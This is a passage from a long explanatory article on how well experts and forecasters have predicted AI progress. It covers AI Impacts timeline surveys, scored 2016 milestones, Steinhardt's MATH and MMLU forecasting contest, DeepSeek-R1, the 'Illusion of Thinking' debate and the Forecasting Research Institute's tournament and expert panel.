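Another possible explanation is that respondents picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. If so, the HLMI forecast is largely about desk work, and respondents interpret the two questions as being about different events despite the definitions. The earlier date would then be more believable for cognitive work and less believable for HLMI as defined.

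Newspapers usually report only the HLMI date. In its first report on the 2022 survey, AI Impacts itself said that this date "biasedly" left out the answers on full automation. The later reanalysis suggests, with moderate confidence, that combining the two sets of answers would be better. For 2023, the combined date would fall between 2047 and 2116. Combining them would report the group's uncertainty more honestly, but it would also average two answers that cannot both be right.

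Grace and colleagues accept that when small changes in a question produce large changes in the answers, even combining the answers to any one version does not give an accurate guide. They defend the surveys by arguing that decisions about AI depend on guesses about its future anyway, and that researchers' guesses are better informed than most.

### The same people, three years later

AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time, so its results cannot show whether individuals change their answers. Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 survey, and her colleagues ran another in late 2019 and published it in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*. They invited both new respondents and people who had taken part in 2016.

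Overall, the 2019 respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016. Their target was somewhat easier than the 2016 one, since machines had to manage "every or almost every" task. Among people who answered both surveys, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076.

Zhang and colleagues found that this change was not statistically significant, probably because the group was small. It is therefore weak evidence about whether researchers in general became more sceptical. But at least some people in the group changed their answers considerably, since the date would have stayed at 2062 if everyone had repeated their earlier answer. The average across the field stayed the same despite these changes.

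The combined date does not show how many people changed their forecasts in each direction, because opposite changes cancel out. It also does not distinguish people who reconsidered their forecast from people who forgot it and made up a new one. A regular panel, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel now run by the Forecasting Research Institute, can better distinguish these cases.

### Scoring the milestones of 2016

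The 2016 respondents also estimated when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones and automate four occupations. They expected it to reach 20 of the milestones within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Grace and colleagues wrote at the time that these 20 predictions would provide evidence about how reliable the experts were. Only 24 to 52 people answered each milestone question, so the medians are rough.

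| Milestone | Standard set in 2016 | Median date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Good enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Met in 2019, on a lenient reading |
| Laundry | As good and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Missed |
| Translation | As good as an untrained bilingual person, for most texts and popular languages | 2024 | Probably met |
| High-school history essay | High grades, and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | Met by 2023, apart from a doubt about detectors |
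| Truck driver | Machines could do the job better and more cheaply | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Putnam competition | As good as the best human entrants | 2050 | Met in 2025 |

**Poker.** In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* that their program Pluribus had beaten elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus had not won the World Series of Poker, and unlike in a tournament, every player began each hand with the same number of chips. But the milestone requires only playing "well enough" to win, and a single tournament depends so much on luck that winning one would have been weaker evidence of skill than Pluribus's results over 10,000 hands.

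**Laundry.** By 2022, no robot could fold clothes as well and as fast as a shop employee. In October 2024 the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that could unload a dryer and fold the laundry, but much more slowly than a person. The wording specifies both quality and speed, so it leaves little room for argument.

**Translation.** Microsoft researchers claimed in 2018 to have matched human translators, but only for Chinese news translated into English. In 2024 the organisers of an annual machine translation contest judged systems across eleven language pairs against professional translations, and subtitled their findings *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*. The 2016 milestone requires only the level of a bilingual person without training, and large language models had very probably passed that for widely spoken languages by 2024. Settling the question would require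 comparing the systems with untrained bilinguals and deciding how many kinds of text count as "most".

**The essay.** In March 2023, about three years before the median date, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top mark on the Advanced Placement exam in United States history, a college-level exam for high-school students that includes essays. The doubt concerns the phrase "plagiarism detectors", which in 2016 meant software that looks for copied passages. A newly written essay will normally pass such software. Many schools now also use software meant to recognise machine-written text, and whether an essay has to pass that too depends on whether the phrase is read in its 2016 sense.

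**Truck driving.** The company Aurora began commercial runs without a driver between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, then put an observer back in the cab later that month at the truck manufacturer's request. A motorway route in good weather is only part of the job, and the definition also requires machines to be cheaper than drivers. However, the definition is met if such machines "could be built", even if they aren't in use on every road. In 2027, people with the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

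**The Putnam competition.** The largest of the six errors concerned the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90. Those problems had been public for almost a year. The start-up Axiom then reported that its system had solved all twelve problems from the December 2025 contest, although it took longer than the students were allowed on some of them. The milestone set no time limit, but even with the students' limit, the 45 respondents' median forecast of 2050 was almost certainly wrong by more than two decades.

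Well-calibrated medians should be too late about as often as they are too early. Three of these milestones came early, one came roughly on time and one came late, which does not suggest a general bias. But these six milestones were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot show whether the forecasts for the other 30 were biased. The size of the errors also matters. Respondents were wrong by only a few years on writing but by about 25 years on mathematics.

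The errors also differ by kind of work. Mathematics and writing came sooner than the respondents expected, while the physical task came later. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest ones. If household wiring or laundry turns out to be the last task, great progress in mathematics may bring many milestones forward without changing the HLMI date. In 2023 researchers put wiring a new house 17 years away and proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals 22 years away. The 2016 respondents had put similar mathematical research 43 years away.

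More recent forecasts seem to have erred mainly by underestimating the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that AI experts had expected too little, though they did better than superforecasters. The comparison covers only a short period in which progress was fast.

### A small poll from October 2026

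The answers to the latest AI Impacts survey are from 2024, so a newer but small poll is of some interest. The news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years.

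About two thirds of this group therefore think that AGI is here or no more than five years away, whereas the median HLMI date in the AI Impacts survey was 2042. Part of the difference comes from the poll's definition, which leaves out physical work and cost. Almost two years of further progress may also explain some of it. The poll had only 103 participants and there is no clear account of who declined, so it isn't enough to establish how much researchers' views have actually changed.

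In the same poll, 52.4% said that AGI will require a fundamental breakthrough. Together with the answers about dates, this means at least 19 of the 103 respondents believe both that AGI needs such a breakthrough and that AGI either exists or will arrive within five years. Some of them may think the breakthrough has already happened, and the others expect it within five years.

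## Preprints that overtook forecasts

AI Impacts published its latest survey answers 21 months after collecting them. Researchers release experimental results sooner by posting preprints (papers made public before peer review), mostly on the server arXiv. One preprint can make a forecast obsolete in a day. A well-documented example comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned in 2021.

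### Four benchmarks and a deadline

Steinhardt's group asked forecasters to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two test language models. MATH contains high-school competition problems with one exact answer each, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, some at professional level. Of the other two, one tests recognition of video clips, and the other tests recognition of images altered to fool the system.

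*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes the contest's design and first results. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. They gave a probability distribution for each score before the contest closed at the end of September 2021.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
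|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above it |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above it |
| Video clips | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. The results were not fully independent, because a better language model helps on both MATH and MMLU, so the evidence of overconfidence is somewhat weaker than the 5% figure implies.

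The forecasts for MATH were still far too low. The forecasters expected scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, but the field had almost reached the 2025 figure by June 2022. Steinhardt had thought the 2025 forecast surprisingly high.

The contest's low pay and restrictive software explain little of the miss on MATH. The average payout was only about $80 per benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution anyone could enter. But Eli Lifland, a participant with a strong forecasting record, commented that he had not used the full width allowed on MATH, and that the result would very probably have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast by Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters who used software without such limits. They placed a score of 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of their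 forecast for 2026.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Google's Minerva model and reported the winning MATH score on the last day that counted for the forecast. The paper listed 6.9% as the best score published before it. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the median forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic.

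### The assumption that failed

The researchers who created MATH had expected slow progress too. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, tested four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The smallest had 0.1 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and scored 5.4%. The largest had 1.5 billion and scored 6.9%. Accuracy therefore rose by

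(6.9 − 5.4) / log₁₀(1.5 / 0.1) ≈ 1.3 points

for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, going from 6.9% to 40% takes about 26 further tenfold increases, or a model with roughly 10³⁵ parameters, which is the figure they published. They called this impractical and concluded that MATH would probably need new algorithms.

Google built the 540-billion-parameter Minerva from PaLM, its general language model, which scored 8.8% at that size. Further training, mostly on mathematical web pages and arXiv papers with their formulas kept intact, raised the score to 33.6%. To reach 50.3%, Google's team had the model write 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. Voting helps because correct solutions agree on the answer, while wrong ones tend to differ. If 34% of the solutions reach the right answer and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, the right one wins.

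Better training data mattered more than size. The smallest Minerva, with about 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1% without voting, well above the largest PaLM. PaLM's own scores rose by about four points per tenfold increase in size, and at that rate a model would still need around 10¹⁹ parameters to reach 40%. The 2021 paper was therefore right that size alone would not be enough. The mistake was to predict researchers' progress from the trend in size, which assumes that they will keep using the same data and methods.

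One of the 2021 experiments was also misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues found that models did worse on MATH when they wrote out a solution before answering. In January 2022, other Google researchers reported that writing out the steps improves answers to arithmetic problems once a model is large enough. Another group published the voting method in March, and the PaLM preprint followed in April. All three preprints came out after the contest had closed, and Minerva combined the work in them.

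The forecasters could perhaps have allowed for a jump. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed to LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Few people had tried MATH by 2021, so the low record partly reflected lack of effort. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested a model that OpenAI already offered to the public, and it scored 19.1%, nearly three times the published record. The forecasts were judged against the results researchers had reported by the deadline, which were lower than existing models could achieve.

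Minerva's score of 50.3% may overstate how often the model produced sound mathematics, because the team marked an answer correct if the final result matched, even if the reasoning was flawed. The contest used the same standard, so this doesn't affect the forecasters' error.

### The second year

By June 2023 the best eligible scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared them with several forecasts from the previous summer, including his own. The MATH score was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, but their median for MMLU was 72.5%, and the actual score again fell far outside their distribution.

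Forecasters can also overestimate progress. On the forecasting website Metaculus, users who had seen what happened the year before answered the question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*. Their recorded median for 2023 was 76.3%, and the middle half of their distribution ran from 70.7% to 79.5%. The result was slightly below that range.

Whether the crowd's forecast was too high or too low also depended on a contest rule. The 69.6% came from OpenAI's preprint *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which also described a better way to choose among a model's solutions. That method added about ten points, which would have put the score close to 80%, above the crowd's median, but the contest did not allow the training data it used. A preprint in August 2023 then reported 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Readers of Steinhardt's post argued over whether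 that should count, since the competitions behind MATH ban calculators.

### More preprints than anyone can read

Minerva was one of several thousand AI preprints posted that month. *Forecasting the Future of Artificial Intelligence with Machine Learning-Based Link Prediction* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2023) found that the monthly number of AI and machine learning papers on arXiv had been doubling about every 23 months, or growing about 44% a year. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) counted AI publications of every kind and found slower growth, from about 102,000 in 2013 to 242,000 in 2023, or 9% a year. Some of arXiv's growth therefore probably came from more authors choosing to post there. By late 2024 arXiv was receiving about 24,000 papers a month across all subjects, roughly 800 a day.

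Language models have made papers easier to produce, and arXiv has tightened its rules in response. According to its notice *Attention Authors* (2025), since 31 October 2025 it has accepted computer science review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. The Decoder, an AI news site, linked the change to a flood of such papers, many of them written with AI.

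The second change penalizes carelessness in any kind of paper. FlowingData (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, as saying that authors take full responsibility for everything in a paper, however they produced it. Those who submit unchecked output from a language model now risk a one-year ban. arXiv would treat mistakes such as citations of papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers, as proof (CERN Courier, 2026). Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

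Neither rule would have delayed Minerva, because researchers can still post new experimental results before peer review. The first rule does delay survey papers, which many readers rely on to follow a field too large to read in full. A forecaster may therefore see individual results as quickly as before but wait longer for a survey that organizes them. Removing bad surveys should help, but whether that outweighs the delay depends on how quickly journals and conferences review the good ones.

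### Results that stay inside the laboratory

Preprints can also arrive long after the work is done. GPT-4, which set the 2023 record on MMLU, finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's documentation. Hypermind's forecasters were settling on 72.5% that month. OpenAI published GPT-4's scores the following March. In a comment on *AI forecasting two years in*, one participant said they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

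More recently, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model that the public cannot use. Many of them come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs may contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The same model was behind a claim in September about the equations of fluid flow.

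Outsiders can check a Lean proof without access to the model, once they have confirmed that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. But finished manuscripts don't show how often the model failed or how much each success cost, and a forecaster would need both to judge how close such systems are to replacing mathematicians. Anyone who predicted the state of AI mathematics in early October from published work alone was also using outdated evidence.

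Secrecy can also obscure when HLMI arrives. Because HLMI is defined by feasibility, it could arrive some time before anyone outside the laboratory knew, and a forecaster who predicted the correct year might at first seem too early.

### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek posted a preprint on its R1 model and released the model's parameters for anyone to download. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) claimed that R1 matched o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had first previewed four months earlier, and that a model could learn to reason through trial and error, without worked examples from people.

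The training method has the model write a group of answers to each problem. A program checks the final answers, gives each a reward r, and converts the rewards into

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training then makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an A of about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. A right answer therefore counts for more on a hard problem than on one the model nearly always solves.

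DeepSeek first applied this method alone, in a version called R1-Zero. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, its score rose during training from 15.6% to 71.0%. The final R1, which also learned from some worked examples, scored 79.8%, and o1 scored 79.2%. R1 also scored 97.3% on a 500-problem sample of MATH. Hypermind's forecasters had expected 52% on the full benchmark by June 2025.

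On 27 January Nvidia's share price fell 17%, cutting the company's value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips if good models were cheap to train. Their fear was based on a training cost of $5.6 million, for 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This figure came from an earlier DeepSeek preprint about V3, the model from which R1 was developed. The preprint had been public for a month and stated that the figure excluded earlier research and failed experiments.

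R1's performance held up. Anyone could download and test the model, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025. DeepSeek reported there that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, on top of the cost of V3. The company also denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 may have included text generated by those models.

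The claim about learning to reason needed more qualification. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved as many problems or more when given many attempts. This suggests that the training mainly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach occasionally, which is still a large practical gain.

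The prediction about chips did badly. Within two weeks Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had announced plans to spend about $320 billion in 2025, mostly on AI infrastructure, up from about $230 billion in 2024. In July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. Lower costs per answer can increase total demand, and the preprint contained no evidence on whether they would.

For AGI timelines, R1 was stronger evidence about how fast methods spread than about how capable the best systems were. It roughly equalled an existing OpenAI model, and OpenAI had announced in December that its next model scored higher. Anyone who had assumed that the leading laboratory would stay years ahead had good reason to change their forecast.

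### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Five months later, a preprint from Apple appeared to show that such models had a hard limit. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) argued that ordinary mathematics benchmarks are a poor test because models may have seen the answers in training. They instead used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

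"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with their ordinary counterparts. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Beyond some level of difficulty, both kinds scored zero. Near that level, the reasoning models reasoned at less length, although they had not reached their output limits. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much.

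Many commentators took this as evidence against the whole approach. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wrote about it under the headline *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (2025). Within days Alex Lawsen posted a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Anthropic's Claude as an author. Lawsen later explained that it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its objections were serious:

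- Some versions of the river-crossing puzzle were impossible. With six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, no solution exists, yet Apple's team counted the missing solutions as failures.
- Long Tower of Hanoi solutions may not fit in the space allowed. Some models stopped and noted that the full list would be too long, and they did well when asked for a program that generates the moves.

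The objection about space explains only part of the result. Apple's team allowed up to 64,000 tokens, or word fragments. At about ten tokens a move, a ten-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens, or 20,000 if the model writes the list twice. Accuracy collapsed at around eight to ten disks, when solutions were still well under the limit.

Small errors may explain more of the failures, because Apple's team required every move to be correct. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks less than 2% of the time. Its score drops steeply even though its skill at each move stays the same. Small errors don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

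*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) reran two of the puzzles. Once the unsolvable versions were removed, models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at about eight disks, even when they could work through the moves in stages. The new tests therefore overturned the river-crossing result but mostly supported the Tower of Hanoi result as a finding about how reliably models from early 2025 carried out long procedures by hand.

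The puzzle results did not establish a limit on later models. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Olympiad problems need short, original arguments, so these scores do not refute the puzzle results, but they are strong evidence against forecasts of a general slowdown based on those results. Meanwhile, researchers at the evaluation organisation METR had begun to track the same weakness over time by measuring the length of tasks that models can complete.

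### Predicting which idea will work

Because new results can overturn forecasts, forecasters would like to predict the results themselves. A 2023 study by Krenn and colleagues attempted an early version of this. They extracted about 64,000 concepts from 143,000 AI papers and linked any two that had appeared together in a title or abstract. The task was to use the network as it stood in a given year to predict which unlinked concepts researchers would combine over the next few years.

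The best methods often scored above 0.9 on a measure called AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen pair that later became linked above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Methods built on hand-chosen features of the network did better than neural networks that learned from the raw data. When new links are rare, most of a method's predictions can be wrong even if its AUC is high. Suppose 100 of 100,000 pairs become linked, and a method puts 90 of them among its top 10,000. Its AUC is about 0.9, but fewer than 1% of those top pairs become linked. A new link means only that someone tried the combination, which may not have worked.

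Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested directly whether a language model could predict which research ideas would succeed. They gave the model descriptions of two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways to get past a chatbot's safety training, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Both ideas in each pair came from the same conference paper so that the conditions matched. The idea that won on more benchmarks counted as the better one.

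The team trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than the model's knowledge. The model could search for related papers, but only older ones.

| Test | Pairs | Trained system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 1,585 | 77.0% | 51.9% for GPT-4.1 without the training |
| Language research | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% for a majority vote of five experts |
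| Unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | No human score |

The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, and most had published on the topic they judged. Even when Wen and colleagues picked the best expert for each topic after seeing the results, those experts were right on only 60% of pairs. The trained system's lead over the majority vote was seven pairs out of 45, so its size is very uncertain.

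The claim that untrained models do no better than guessing is also too harsh. Each model judged every pair twice, the second time with the ideas in reverse order, and the team marked the pair wrong if the two answers disagreed. Random guessing would score 25% under that rule, not 50%. Part of the gain from training may therefore come from learning to give consistent answers.

The unpublished ideas are the fairest test, because nobody could have leaked the outcomes. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system got 21 of the 33 pairs right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak. The fall from 77% doesn't necessarily mean that the system had relied on leaked information, because the unpublished ideas all concerned language models, and it did about as well on them as on the published language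 pairs.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the system relied on shortcuts. Neither adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas nor the age of an idea made much difference. They had a language model suggest hundreds of other features that might give the winner away, such as more complex mathematics. Across the 289 they kept, average accuracy was 81.3% where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it pointed the other way. The system therefore seems to use surface features to some extent, but it does not depend on them. They accept that they can't rule out other shortcuts.

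A later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), describes much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, trained on pairs of ideas from public benchmark leaderboards. Leaderboards supply far more examples than hand-checked papers, but their entries often differ in computing power and tuning as well as in the idea, so it is harder to tell why one beat another.

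### Predicting when a result will come

Choosing between two ideas is much easier than predicting when a breakthrough will happen, because someone has already thought of both ideas and specified how to test them. In September 2021, a good judge might have picked further training on mathematical text over simply making the model larger. To forecast Minerva's date, the judge would also have had to guess that a company would try this training on its largest model, combine it with two techniques that nobody had yet published, and post the result by 30 June 2022.

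In his forecast for 2023, Steinhardt modeled the timing of new papers as random arrivals at a steady average rate. With about 1.7 major language-model papers a year, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. With about 1.1 major papers a year on mathematics, the chance of none is e^(−1.1), or 33%. If the two fields were independent, the chance of a year with no major paper in either would be 6%. He raised this to about 12% because a slow year for one would probably be slow for the other.

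He then listed what a new paper might improve, such as more training data or better step-by-step answers, and estimated the gain from each. He thought a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine, and the actual gain was about 19. He later found that he had identified most of the sources of the gain but had forgotten that later general models would also train on more data.

That method worked because Minerva had shown which ingredients mattered, so forecasters only had to estimate the next year's improvements. To do the same for AGI, they would need to know what is still missing and how quickly researchers supply it. If AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, as about half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought, forecasters can't calculate that rate from past cases because there are none.

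## The 2022 tournament and the expert panel that followed it

Steinhardt's contest covered only benchmark scores, so it couldn't show whether people who misjudged AI's progress in mathematics were also wrong about AGI. To test that, the same people must answer both short-range and long-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has done this twice, in a 2022 tournament and in a monthly panel since 2025.

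### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 172 questions dealt with AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some would resolve within two or three years and others not until 2100. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts in relevant fields and 89 were superforecasters, people whose forecasts had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments.

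According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. The rest had done very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Researchers have found that superforecasters stay accurate for several years on geopolitical questions, but those questions rarely require a view about how fast a technology will improve.

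*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online summary that swaps the numbers of experts and superforecasters, describes four stages. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's forecasts and arguments and could revise their own. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so for distant questions participants also predicted what the other participants would say. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it rewards knowing the common view, which may be wrong.

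The organisers hoped that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' judgement would lead the two groups to agree. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they still disagreed on most of the risks, even after months of discussion and with money at stake.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY, a benchmark used in these questions, tests whether a model understands long passages of text.

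| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A benchmark score can take many values, so the first three rows are best read as the chance each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes give a 7% chance to something that then happens. Four low superforecaster figures are stronger evidence of poor calibration than one, but the questions are related because one better language model can raise several scores at once.

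The MATH forecasts are the hardest to excuse. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% during the tournament's first month, and participants could change their forecasts until 31 October. They had four months to take account of the jump that had surprised Steinhardt's forecasters, but they still expected too little progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the tournament closed, so they could not learn from it.

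The Olympiad forecasts can be scored as answers to a yes-or-no question, with an outcome of 1:

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955

Experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835

The worst possible Brier score is 1, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, so both groups did very badly. The experts had given the event almost four times as much probability as the superforecasters, but their score was only slightly better, because all small probabilities score close to 1 when the event happens.

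These scores are also worse than a full assessment would give, because the July 2025 deadline was chosen after the event. Both groups gave even lower probabilities to a gold-level result by the end of 2023 or 2024, and were right to. Averaging over all three deadlines gives about 0.32 for the superforecasters and 0.28 for the experts, which is still worse than forecasting 50% every time.

### Overestimating climate technology

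Forecasters in the same tournament also erred in the opposite direction. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

So the forecasters did not consistently underestimate technological progress. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. One plausible reason for the difference is that a laboratory can improve a benchmark score with a new model, whereas cheap hydrogen requires factories, equipment and customers.

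The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, a difference small enough to be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

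Participants found it easier to beat the public than to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. When the Forecasting Research Institute made the comparison, individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that move slowly, and simple rules do well on both, so the result doesn't show that extending a trend is the best way to forecast AI. The accuracy of that method also depends heavily on which trend the forecaster extends, as the failed extrapolation from model size on MATH showed.

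Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecast probably did better than predicting no change, though the evidence for this is weak. It did not beat trend extrapolation. A median helps when some people guess too high and others too low. Suppose a benchmark score turns out to be 60%, and five people had predicted 40, 50, 55, 70 and 90. On average they are wrong by 15 points, but their median is wrong by 5. If they had instead predicted 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40, both errors would be 30 points. Combining forecasts can't remove an error that everyone shares, and on the AI benchmarks most of the participants erred in the same direction.

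Participants who were more accurate on the short-range questions did not hold distinctive views about the long-range risks. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about risk by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This may be partly because participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, so their forecasts on the resolved questions differed little from everyone else's. A weak relationship would also be hard to detect with 38 questions and such small differences in accuracy. Nobody can yet use these results to identify the participants whose long-range views deserve more trust.

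### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run until 2028. Members receive new questions about once a month and answer with probabilities and written explanations. The first waves included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

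LEAP invites people for their standing in their fields, so its sample is smaller and less open than that of AI Impacts. But it surveys the same people repeatedly, so the institute can see who changes their mind. The mix of professions seems to matter less than one might expect. Of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, though chance alone would produce about 20.

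Individuals differed far more. A quarter of the experts thought that drugs discovered by AI would make up at least half of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, and another quarter thought the share would be 10% or less.

### One figure, three questions

The panel's best-known early result was a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, although the experts had not been asked how likely such progress was. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and finds new cures for cancer. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* used the panel's results to contrast expert opinion with technology executives' claims.

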